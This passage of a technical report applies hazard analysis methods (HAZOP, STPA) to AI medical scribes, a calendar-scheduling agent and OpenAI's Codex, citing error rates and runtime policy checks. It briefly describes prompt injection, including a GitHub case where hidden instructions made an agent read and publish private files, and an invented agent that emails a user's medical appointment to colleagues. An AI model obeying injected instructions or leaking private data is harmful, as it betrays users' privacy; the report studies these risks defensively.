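Each deviation here can cause a deviation in the note, just as a loss of cooling water can cause high pressure in the next vessel, so the worksheet for the note has no column for causes. The team can trace some errors to the prompt or the recording, but for others it may find no explanation except that the model sometimes produces them.

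Software can check several of these rows without a language model, by confirming that the transcript belongs to the right patient, that the recording ran to the end and that its parts are in order. The instruction rows are harder to check, because a team can read an instruction and still not know how the model will respond to it.

The study shows how unpredictable this can be. The table gives three of its experiments, each covering 25 notes.

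| Experiment | Prompt or workflow | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Structured prompt with a template | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8 | Different template and more detailed style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 5 | Model first extracts a list of facts, then writes the note from it | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The prompt in experiment 8 contained instructions to include important negative findings and to write "unknown" when the transcript didn't give a problem's status. It no longer contained a warning that every decision was "life or death". Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but these two prompts differ in so many places that the improvement can't be attributed to a particular line. In another series, which produced structured data for record systems, successive changes to the prompt cut major omissions from 61 to 0, while hallucinations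 fell only from 4 to 3.

Experiment 5 gives the most useful result for a HAZOP team. Extracting the facts before writing the note produced six times as many major hallucinations as experiment 3, yet a team could easily have entered this step in the "action" column as a sensible precaution. The effect of a prompt change is usually harder to predict than that of an interlock on a burner, so the change needs testing before anyone counts it as a safeguard.

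A 2025 experiment at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested a much smaller change, adding one line to the prompt. According to the AI vendor Respan, researchers wrote 300 short patient cases, planted one invented detail in each, such as a fake laboratory test, and gave the cases to six models. The models hallucinated in 65.9% of cases by default and in 44.2% with the added line. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, did not help. The line removed about a third of the errors, a large effect for such a small change, but left too many for it to be a good safeguard. The planted details correspond to deviations in the "source" parameter, so a scribe that also reads old records could have the same problem when a record contains a mistake.

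*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan that sometimes gave an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record, an "as well as" deviation in HAZOP terms. The developers rewrote the prompts to forbid new values and required a nurse to check every note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they removed the node by displaying recorded vital signs directly instead of using the model. They kept the model for summarising radiology and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

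### Sampling and the likelihood of a row

A worksheet row such as "the note contains a drug that nobody mentioned" describes a kind of error. The model may make this error in one consultation out of 20 or one out of 20,000, and the team has little basis for choosing between those figures. Plant engineers can draw on experience of how often pumps stop, but a newly configured model has no such history. The team can identify the error and judge how serious it is, but someone then has to measure how often it occurs.

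The rate varies between consultations, because some are harder to summarise than others, and between runs, because the same consultation can produce different notes. Asgari and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which suppresses most of the variation between runs. They therefore measured the differences between consultations but did not test repeated sampling. A company whose product samples with more randomness would need to run each test transcript several times.

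It would also need more transcripts. The best prompt for structured data produced no major omissions in 25 notes. But if a fraction *p* of notes contains an error, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even if 11% of all notes had a major omission, a test of 25 would find none about 5% of the time, since 0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05. So 25 notes are too few to show that an error belongs in the study's lowest band of likelihood, under 1%. That would take about 300 notes without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. Asgari and colleagues also compared successive prompts on the same transcripts, so their best results may partly reflect how well the prompts fit those 25 conversations.

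A measured rate applies only to the tested combination of model, prompt and document type. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. A newer model doesn't guarantee a lower rate. Respan reports that in a follow-up to the Mount Sinai experiment, GPT-5 hallucinated in 65% of cases and the older GPT-4o in 53%. When a supplier replaces the model, the clinic can keep its worksheet rows, but it has to measure the rates again.

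### What NHS England asks for

England's health service already requires a hazard analysis for these products. NHS England published *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) in April of that year. According to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025), the guidance told organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, identify the main risks, complete the documents required by the safety standard DCB0160 and monitor the product in use. The current version, from July 2026, keeps these steps.

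DCB0160 covers organisations that use health software, and a companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the manufacturer analyses the product first, and the clinic or hospital then assesses how it will configure and use it. The safety officer, who must be a senior registered clinician, oversees a hazard log that lists each hazard, its possible effect on patients, the controls and the remaining risk. A HAZOP worksheet could supply most of those entries. Dividing the analysis between the manufacturer and the clinic or hospital also fits the idea of a bounded deployment, since the same scribe may need a different analysis in a GP surgery than in a hospital ward.

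The hazards NHS England lists for scribes resemble the guideword rows above. They include missing critical information ("no" or "part of"), incorrect information or context ("other than") and delayed outputs ("late"). Its guidance gives the example of a product that treats a patient's hypothetical remark as a confirmed diagnosis. NHS England tells buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on rates of errors and omissions, to audit notes after deployment, and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It therefore asks for both the list of hazards and the measurements that a sampled model needs.

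It doesn't require guidewords. NHS England's explanation of the standards names several ways to find hazards, including functional failure analysis and SWIFT, a structured "what if?" discussion, but not HAZOP. The Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* describes the technique as an efficient alternative to HAZOP. SWIFT may be enough for a clinic with little time, but a team that applies guidewords to the plan section is more likely to consider that the summary might say to recheck in two months instead of two weeks.

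The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address AI and ambient voice technology. A consultation on revising them closed in September 2026.

The guidance also warns that a scribe may acquire new functions unintentionally or through a user's instructions. For example, a doctor who can type free-text requests might get feedback on their own performance, which is outside the product's purpose. NHS England expects suppliers to build in safeguards against this, and organisations to review any change in what the product does. Larger, intended changes are also likely. In a joint letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA say that scribes are likely to start ordering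 medicines and diagnostic tests. An order can take effect before anyone reads the note, so ordering would need its own node.

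## A calendar agent with three tools

A hazard analysis of an agent has to cover its actions as well as its text, because nobody can take back an email the agent has sent, whereas a doctor can correct a draft note before anyone relies on it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example, an office assistant that resolves clashes in a user's calendar.

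The agent runs after every calendar edit. If a new entry clashes with an old one, the agent can delay, cancel or move a meeting, and it has to tell the people affected. It has three tools: `list_events` returns every event with its details, `update_event` changes one event, and `send_email` sends a message to an address. A conventional program could apply a fixed rule to every clash, but an agent can also negotiate a new time by email.

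In the example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon tomorrow, when they already have a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals details of the appointment. There is no attacker, and the agent needs each kind of call to do its job. Doshi and colleagues made up the example, so it doesn't show how often real agents do this.

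A second language model could check outgoing emails for sensitive details. Doshi and colleagues object that the developers would have to anticipate the problem first. Even then, the second model might not recognise an appointment title as sensitive, or might block a harmless message. They prefer rules that ordinary software can enforce whatever the model writes, even if this makes the agent somewhat less autonomous and useful.

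### From stakeholders to specifications

Doshi and colleagues adapt the steps of STPA to find those rules. They list the people the agent affects, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss, such as putting private information in an email, and decide which losses are important enough to address. The table summarizes their two chains of reasoning.

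| | The user | Other people at the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Direct | Indirect |
| Value | Privacy | Timely communication |
| Loss | Private information leaks | News of a change arrives late |
| Requirement | REQ1: notices contain only essential details of the event, and nothing private unless the user authorises it | REQ2: after every update, the agent promptly notifies all other attendees |
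| Specification | SPEC1: an event's details are private to its attendees, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient shouldn't see | SPEC2: one email to every attendee directly follows each `update_event` call |

The requirements contain words such as "essential" and "promptly", which a model can interpret but a program can't check. The specifications replace them with conditions on data and on the order of calls. SPEC1 is an example of information-flow control, in which software attaches labels to data and checks them wherever the data could leave the system. Bob may learn the meeting's new time because he attends the meeting, but an email to him may not include the title of the medical appointment, which he doesn't attend.

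Translating the requirements into specifications changes some of their meaning. REQ2 requires prompt notice, but SPEC2 specifies only the order of the calls, so an agent that stalls for three hours between the update and the email still meets it. SPEC1 may also be stricter than intended. The agent chose 3 p.m. because of the medical appointment, so on a literal reading the new time is derived from private information. SPEC1 would then forbid the email that SPEC2 requires. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, which would resolve the conflict but require asking the user another question.

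The labels are also hard to track through a language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet tell which inputs influenced which part of a model's output, so the software must assume the output carries the labels of everything the model read. Because `list_events` returns the whole calendar, every later email would count as containing the medical appointment. As one remedy, Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

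### Four tiers and a check in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers.

| Tier | What the software does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Private data may not go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Every attendee gets an email after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | The first notice to each attendee needs no approval |
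| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

A separate program would intercept every tool call before it takes effect, so the rules would hold even if the model ignored its instructions. Developers could choose how strict to make the rules. The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention blocks all email once the agent has called `list_events`. This would prevent the leak, but together with SPEC2 it would also prevent the agent from doing its job, because the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash and then couldn't send the notice that every update requires.

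The mustlist is harder to enforce than the blocklist, because a program that approves or refuses calls can't act on a call the agent never makes. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes this limit in policies that can require a past condition but not a follow-up action. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks an agent's calls at runtime, includes duties the agent must fulfil before declaring a task finished. A similar rule could keep the calendar agent from finishing until it has notified everyone.

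All of this depends on someone supplying the labels. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard whose tool descriptions carry only a few optional hints. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A label could also be "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

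To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the extended protocol in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser searches for sequences of steps that break a given rule. It quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an external email when the policies were absent, but found none once the policies and confirmation steps were in place. The agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, so the policies didn't prevent leaks just by blocking all of its work.

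The analyser checks every sequence up to a set number of steps, so it could miss a leak that takes more. The sequences come from a logical model in which the labels are correct by assumption, and the analysis involved no language model or real mailbox. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. Their result is like showing from a plant drawing that an interlock would keep a burner off, before anyone has installed the interlock.

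### Guidewords for an email

Doshi and colleagues did not use HAZOP, but a team could apply it to the same agent by treating each tool as a node and writing a design intent for it. For `send_email`, the intent might be "After a meeting changes, send every other attendee one email within five minutes, during working hours, giving the meeting's title, new time and place, and nothing from any other event."

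The table below is this report's own, based on that intent, and uses the same example with a third attendee, Carol. The last column compares each row with Doshi and colleagues' two specifications.

| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Consequence | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | No | The agent moves the meeting and emails nobody | Bob and Carol turn up at noon | SPEC2 |
| Sending | More | Bob gets the same notice four times | Bob starts to ignore the agent's emails | SPEC2 |
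| Recipients | Less | Only Bob gets a notice | Carol turns up at noon | SPEC2 |
| Recipients | Other than | The notice goes to a different Bob | An outsider learns about the meeting, and the right Bob misses the change | Both |
| Content | As well as | The notice gives the new time and mentions the medical appointment | Colleagues learn about the user's treatment | SPEC1 |
| Content | Part of | The notice leaves out the new time | Bob has to ask | Neither |
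| Content | Reverse | The notice says the meeting has moved from 3 p.m. to noon | Bob turns up at noon | Neither |
| Timing | Early | The notice goes out at 2 a.m. | Carol's phone wakes her | Neither |
| Timing | Late | The notice arrives at 12.30 p.m. | Bob has already waited half an hour | Neither |
| Order | Before | The notice goes out before the update, which then fails | Bob comes at 3 p.m., but the calendar still says noon | Neither |
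| Order | After | The agent moves two other meetings before it sends the notice | The run stops early and nobody gets the notice | SPEC2 |

The team finds the privacy leak by applying "as well as" to the content. They don't have to think of medical appointments in particular, because the intent excludes information from every other event. They use "no" and "late" to find notices that are missing or arrive too late to be useful.

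Neither specification covers five of the eleven rows. The "reverse" row is probably the most serious of these, since the email is wrong even though it goes to the right people at the right moment and contains nothing private. STPA might still find such errors, because if Doshi and colleagues had listed accuracy among the attendees' values, their method could have led to a requirement for it.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to STPA, because the intent above was written with the leak already in mind. Anyone who knows about the leak will write that an email should contain nothing from other events. A team starting from "tell the attendees about the change" might consider it a courtesy to include the reason.

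The other two tools need their own rows. For `update_event`, "as well as" means the agent also writes the reason into the description of the shared meeting, where Bob and Carol can read it. This is another route for the same leak, and SPEC1 as written would not stop it because it restricts only `send_email`. For `list_events`, "part of" means the tool returns an incomplete calendar, and the agent may then move the meeting to a time that is already taken.

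### Thirty-three rows and 59,049 sequences

Applying eleven guidewords to three tools gives 33 rows. Applying them to each parameter separately gives more. The five parameters used for `send_email` would give 55 combinations for that tool alone, though many would be meaningless. This is still a small study compared with Guiochet's robot projects.

The number of action sequences grows much faster than the number of rows. With three tools, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of ten calls, without counting differences in what the agent writes in each call. A fourth tool, such as web search, would add 11 rows, for a total of 44, but would raise the number of ten-call sequences to 1,048,576.

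A team can't ignore the sequences, because ordinary calls can cause harm in combination. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in an email or web page can steer an agent into such a combination. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which hidden instructions made an agent read private files and then publish them. A coding agent may have good reason to read private files or publish code, so a rule against either action would block normal work.

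A rule about ordered pairs of calls can cover many sequences at once. Three tools form only nine ordered pairs, counting a tool followed by itself. Suppose the meeting has one other attendee, so SPEC2 requires an email immediately after each update. Let *a*ₙ be the number of sequences of *n* calls that obey this rule. Such a sequence can start with a listing or an email, followed by any permitted sequence of *n* − 1 calls. Otherwise it starts with an update and an email, followed by any permitted sequence of *n* − 2 calls. This gives

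*a*ₙ = 2*a*ₙ₋₁ + *a*ₙ₋₂, with *a*₀ = 1 and *a*₁ = 2.

For ten calls, a single rule about one pair of tools allows 5,741 sequences and excludes the other 53,308, about 90% of the total, without anyone listing them.

Rules about data flows also work when the two calls are far apart. If the agent reads the appointment's title, makes eight unrelated calls and then writes an email, the privacy label still applies. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy language that describes allowed sequences of calls as patterns and can carry values from one call to a later one. For the calendar agent, such a policy could require every email address to match an attendee of the event the agent has just changed.

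These rules still miss some failures. They can't detect a wrong time in an email unless someone writes a rule that compares the email with the calendar. They can also miss harm that builds up through repetition. Suppose Bob has a similar agent that moves the meeting back. The two agents could exchange updates and notices all night, with every update followed by the right email. A limit on changes per meeting would stop them, but someone has to think of it first. The guideword "more", applied to the number of updates, can help someone do so because it describes this failure.

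### The people and software around the model

A worksheet limited to tool calls would leave out decisions about the agent itself. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) examined one such decision in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. Their example was an app that recommends hiking trails, in which a language model answers questions by calling a trail website's API. The control action they analysed was data scientists changing the model or its prompts, rather than the model calling the API.

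They used a checklist of six ways a control action can go wrong. It splits up some of STPA's four types, and each item is close to a HAZOP guideword. The examples below are this report's own and apply the checklist to replacing the model in the calendar agent.

| Checklist item | Nearest guideword | Replacing the calendar agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | The company keeps a model with a known fault |
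| Incorrect | Other than | The company installs a model that handles the tools badly |
| Mistimed | Early, late | The new model goes live before anyone has tested it |
| Wrong sequence | Before, after | The company changes the prompt first, and the old model misreads it |
| Prolonged | More, applied to duration | A trial on a few users continues for months without a decision |
| Stopped early | Less, applied to duration | The company ends the trial before any difficult clashes occur |

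For the trail app, Hong, Timperley and Kästner found that upgrading too early could disrupt the service and upgrading too late could leave users with poor performance. With help from GPT-4o, they identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and explored new safeguards for only three. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars, but the researchers warn that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable, even for simple software. The app only looks up trails, so the analysis grew mainly because of the range of people and losses they considered. Doshi and colleagues kept the calendar example short by following only two losses.

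Software can make sure nobody skips an item on such a checklist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to their own tool, which uses language models to draft STPA analyses. For every control action, the tool creates one entry for each of the four unsafe types, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. One hazard was that the tool could email a report that still contained errors. The tool now holds such reports until automatic checks find no errors or an engineer gives a written reason to proceed.

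In the main analysis, the model listed 13 losses and 15 hazards. It filled all 156 entries (39 control actions with four types each) and marked none as inapplicable. By contrast, Guiochet's analysts could interpret only a minority of the message deviations they considered. The model may have invented some hazards to fill the entries, and Tetteh and colleagues had no independent ratings from safety engineers to settle this.

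The method is also complete only for the control actions that the model lists. Four models given the same tool description produced between 48 and 248 unsafe control actions. Tetteh and colleagues did not test HAZOP, but a HAZOP team that lets a model choose the nodes would probably face the same problem.

### What a narrow task costs

Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task. They argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because their wide scope makes it hard to state precise safety requirements. SPEC2, for example, makes sense for an agent that only resolves clashes, since attendees need to know when a meeting moves. A general assistant with the same three tools might also correct a spelling mistake in a title, and emailing every attendee about that would be a nuisance. If it added a note about a colleague's surprise party to an event the colleague attends, the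 email would spoil the surprise.

A later review by some of the same researchers, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), offers limited support for their view. It examined 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of agents. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across tasks, while five of the 25 for domain-specific agents did. However, benchmarks show only the rules that researchers chose to write down, and more may be possible. The other 20 domain-specific benchmarks also show that a narrow task doesn't guarantee precise rules.

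The difficulty may have a deeper cause. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that the relation between a task and its safe execution can be more complex than the relation between the task and its execution alone. So an agent that has learned to handle new tasks may still fail to handle them safely.

Rules need not make a narrow agent less useful. Hong, She and colleagues analysed the requirements for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and an agent for medical records, and found that program code could enforce 74% of them. When they tested the agents without such checks, the agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20 to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. Task success was higher with the checks in every comparison that used the same tools, although some of the increases could be due to chance. Success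 possibly rose because a refused call came with an error message, which helped the agent try something else.

The medical-records test also included a version with broader tools. The table gives the results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on the 300 ordinary tasks.

| Tools | Tasks with a known violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| General tools for reading and sending data | 39% | 64% |
| Eight specific tools | 23% | 59% |
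| Eight specific tools with code checks | 0% | 67% |

The zero follows from the design, because the checks reject any call that breaks one of the rules counted here. The difference in success between the first and last rows is small enough to be due to chance, so this test shows no clear drawback to narrower tools. But all 300 tasks were within the scope of the eight tools, so the test could not measure the main drawback, which is that an agent can no longer help with anything outside its scope.

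The effort also depends on the kind of rule. Of the 93 requirements that code could enforce, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The other five needed rules about data flows or the order of calls. Both of Doshi and colleagues' specifications are of this more demanding kind.

Information-flow control can make an agent much less useful. *APPA* (2026), a system of this kind, achieved between 64.2 and 91% utility in tests, with no observed attacks in 1,320 guarded runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents sometimes legitimately need to release sensitive information, and cautious rules can prevent this. For example, the user might want the agent to tell a manager about the medical appointment.

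The developers could avoid most of this burden by replacing `send_email` with a narrower tool that takes a meeting, looks up its attendees and sends them its current title, time and place in a fixed format. The model would no longer write the message or choose the recipients. This would remove the "as well as" leak by email and prevent several other deviations in the table, if the calendar entry is correct and its title contains nothing private. But the agent could no longer negotiate a new time by email, which was one reason for using an agent.

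The work could also be divided between two agents. One would read the calendar and pass on only the free times, and the other would write to Bob without seeing the medical appointment. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated such arrangements without a language model. Restrictive labels spread less when the sensitive tools were given to particular agents, and also when there were more agents. Neither measure stopped the spread entirely, and the researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Adding agents also adds connections to monitor. If every agent can communicate with every other, five agents have 10 connections and twenty have 190.

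A company that reschedules hundreds of meetings a week may lose little that matters by using a narrow agent, but someone who bought a general assistant to handle whatever comes up would lose most of what they paid for.

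## OpenAI's Codex interface in 2022

A company that sells access to a language model often doesn't know what its customers will build with it. OpenAI was in this position with Codex, a model it had further trained on public code from GitHub. Customers could use Codex through GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, or through an API, which let their own programs send it almost any request. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI looked for the dangers. It is an early hazard analysis of a language model open to many uses, and it has no nodes, guidewords or design intent.

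### Measuring the model first

Khlaaf and colleagues point out that risk assessments normally rely on knowing roughly what a system can do and how it fails. Engineers assessing a new pump have that knowledge, but nobody had it for Codex. The researchers therefore tested what the model could do before assessing what harm it could cause, although they admit that this order may seem counter-intuitive.

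"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" (2022) grades requests by complexity to find how complex a request can become before Codex fails. The paper argues that a generated program can only be judged against a specification, and Codex's only specification was what the user typed. The measures of complexity come from formal specification languages, in which engineers state precisely what a program must do.

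| What the request involved | How Codex performed |
|---|---|
| Relationships between variables | Encouraging with two or three variables, poor with four or more |
| Conditions over time, such as never dividing by zero | Fairly good on short or common tasks, poor on complex and unusual ones |
| Processes that run at the same time | No correct solutions |
| A program with several modules | Struggled to work out the structure |
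| Strict limits on what a program may reveal about secret data | Lacked even the building blocks |

Whether the code was correct often depended on a single word in the prompt. That would be awkward for a deviation analysis, because the prompt is the closest thing Codex had to a design intent. The evaluation also assumed a user experienced in writing requirements, because it was meant to find the upper limit of the model's ability.

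### Sources, losses and a risk index

Khlaaf and colleagues listed six sources of hazard, which take the place of the nodes a HAZOP team would list: applications, alignment, system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They used "alignment" to mean how well the model's behaviour matches the user's intentions.

They then defined four kinds of loss for language models in general. Direct harm includes injury, property damage and violations of rights. Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation covers output that leads someone else to do harm. Discriminatory harm could come from a loan-scoring tool that disadvantages one group without the staff noticing. Consequential error covers false beliefs that damage people's lives, so a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating doesn't count.

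Each hazard received a severity rating from 1 to 4 and a likelihood rating from A to E, under a scheme adapted from a US military safety standard. These ratings form a risk index, which determines what the company must do.

| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Management review |
| B Probable | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Management review |
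| C Occasional | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Accept |
| D Remote | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Management review | Accept |
| E Improbable | Management review | Management review | Management review | Accept |

One sample row concerns safety-critical systems. The source is "applications", and the hazard is that Codex gives people abilities that only states had before. The trigger is a user who describes an aerospace or weapons system in general terms and gets working code for part of it. Malicious groups could then build such systems more easily and kill civilians or soldiers, so the severity is 1. Khlaaf and colleagues rated the likelihood E because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. The controls were limits on the number of requests and on nested and helper functions, and with them the rating became 3E.

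That last step is hard to follow. The limit on requests reduced the severity rating, from deaths to injuries or errors affecting a few people, whereas one would expect it to reduce the likelihood, which was already at its lowest level. The change also has no practical effect, since 1E and 3E both call for management review. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that it was still unclear how far each control lowers the index.

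The likelihood was rated low because the model was weak, and coding models have improved greatly since. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write that language models generate program code of nearly human quality from modest prompts. This doesn't show that a model can design a weapon, but the event can no longer be rated improbable on the grounds that models can do "only narrow tasks". If the likelihood rises by one level, to 1D, senior managers have to decide whether to accept the risk, and if it rises by two, to 1C, the company has to stop and fix the problem.

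Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk could grow as the model advanced, and in this row they called for continuous evaluation of its capabilities. A plant's HAZOP needs review when someone changes the plant, and this row needed review whenever OpenAI released a better model, even if customers kept using the same interface for the same purposes.

### What the missing intent changed

The published table has three sample rows. The last column below is a worked comparison with HAZOP.

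| Hazard | Index before and after controls | Does the output depart from what the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build a weapons system | 1E, then 3E | No |
| Codex writes biased code, such as a program that assumes there are only two genders | 2B, then 2C | Perhaps not, if the user made the same assumption |
| Codex continues buggy code with more bugs | 2B, then 2C | Yes: "other than" or "as well as" |

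Only the third row is clearly a deviation, in this case from the user's intent. OpenAI had no intent of its own to judge the other two rows against, so the analysis had to start from losses.

This probably made the analysis broader than a guideword study of code suggestions would have been. It includes lost programming jobs, export controls, and developers who trust the tool so much that they stop checking its work. But the six sources provide no way to tell when the list is complete. A team considering "economic and environmental effects" can always think of another one, whereas a team studying a pipe knows it has finished when it has applied every guideword to every parameter.

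The one boundary was that Codex was supposed to write code, and one of the listed hazards was that people would use it as a general chatbot. In HAZOP terms, this is the guideword "other than" applied to the type of output. It is one of the easier hazards to check for, and Khlaaf and colleagues suggest software that detects when an output contains no code.

### Stating the domain first

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf, who helped create the framework, writes that its hazard sources were too general to lead an assessor systematically to hazards, and that it was unclear how to apply the framework across many uses.

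Khlaaf traces the problem to the lack of a defined operational envelope. A model's hazards depend on its application, and a general-purpose model has so many applications that assessing its risk becomes intractable. Most algorithm audits test general properties without considering the application, so a company can't use them to find where the system stops behaving properly. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in a storm. Someone therefore has to define an operational design domain before assessing the risks within it. A model that serves many domains needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same risk can have different sources and consequences in different domains.

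Khlaaf supports this with a comparison to aviation. Regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no certificate for a generic vehicle that might fly, float or drive. Khlaaf argues that it would therefore be unproductive to insist on evaluating general models for every conceivable task before assessing any particular use. Doshi and colleagues took a similar position when they gave their calendar agent a single task.

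*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further than Khlaaf, who allows a general model in any domain that someone has assessed. It calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical applications should use simpler models instead.

Khlaaf uses five categories to describe a domain. The right-hand column applies them to an invented case, a payroll company whose programmers use a coding model.

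| Category | What it covers | Payroll company |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Monthly pay |
| Users and agents | Users, developers, people whose data the system handles, and people who check its work | Six programmers, one reviewer, 900 employees |
| Vector | Where a hazard arises or spreads, such as training data, the model or an interface | Suggestions in the code editor |
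| Protected characteristics | Race, disability, religion and others | Pregnancy and maternity |
| Assets | Data, money, equipment and others | Wages and personnel records |

The team can then write an intent for the code: "calculate each employee's pay under the current contract and leave rules." Applying the guideword "part of" gives a possible deviation, in which the function leaves out maternity pay. The consequence is that some employees can't pay their rent, and the action is to test the function on employees who are on leave. In the Codex table, the same event would probably fall under code with bugs.

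A domain also establishes what a probability is measured over, such as a single request or a product's whole life. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model's biased output is "occasional", with a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. At the lower figure, a service with a million requests a day would produce about a thousand biased outputs daily if the probability applies to each request, but would probably never produce one if it applies to the whole life of one company's product.

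Working through the categories can still take a long time. Khlaaf tells assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider how they interact. The baseline lists have 17 applications, 8 kinds of user or agent, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets. Taking one entry from each gives 108,528 combinations. Fixing the application leaves 6,384, and Zendel and colleagues needed a year for 884. However, a real deployment fixes more than the application, and the payroll company can ignore most of the lists. The categories also show assessors where to look but not what could go wrong there, so a team could reasonably use guidewords alongside them.

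### Harm without deviation

Khlaaf separately points out that, even in a well-defined domain, a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt someone. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane for a turn. Getting into that lane is a system requirement, because it expresses what the car should achieve. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in sharply can meet the system requirement while violating the safety requirement.

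Khlaaf applies the same distinction to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Because values are something stakeholders want from the system, Khlaaf classes alignment as a kind of system requirement, and objects when developers treat a system that meets its intent as safe. Alignment researchers could answer that avoiding harm is one of the values they mean. Khlaaf replies that a well-intended system still needs a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harm that nobody foresaw when writing the specification.

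HAZOP searches for departures from the intent, so it can miss hazards that arise when a system works as intended. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers long assumed a system was safe if it worked as intended, and that the car industry now has a standard for assessing the intended function itself. Two of the Codex hazards arise this way. Codex threatens programmers' jobs when it writes good code, and it helps a weapons builder when it follows the request. Applying guidewords to the quality of the code would find neither hazard.

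A team can close part of this gap by writing the restriction into the intent. If the car should "change lanes without making others brake hard", then applying "more" to the other driver's braking produces the missing row. But someone has to know about the harm before writing the intent, so in these cases the guidewords organise what the team already knows. A team is more likely to discover the harm from a list of losses, like the one for Codex or the one STPA starts with.

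### Why a declared domain may not be enough

Users don't stay inside a declared domain. A car can at least detect that it has left the highway, but the text a model receives may not show that the user's purpose has changed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model asked to rewrite a passage. The request can be identical whether the user is a non-native speaker improving their own work or a student disguising someone else's. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a related objection about robots that take spoken or written instructions. Hazard analysis usually starts from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift", but the behaviour of these robots depends on whatever the user asks for.

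The developer is also responsible for the model it releases. OpenAI had to decide whether to offer Codex at all, and it couldn't wait for thousands of customers to complete their own assessments. Some of them would have had no interest in doing so honestly. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the European Union's AI law requires developers of the highest-impact general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. A hospital or a payroll company could hardly do this for the developer.

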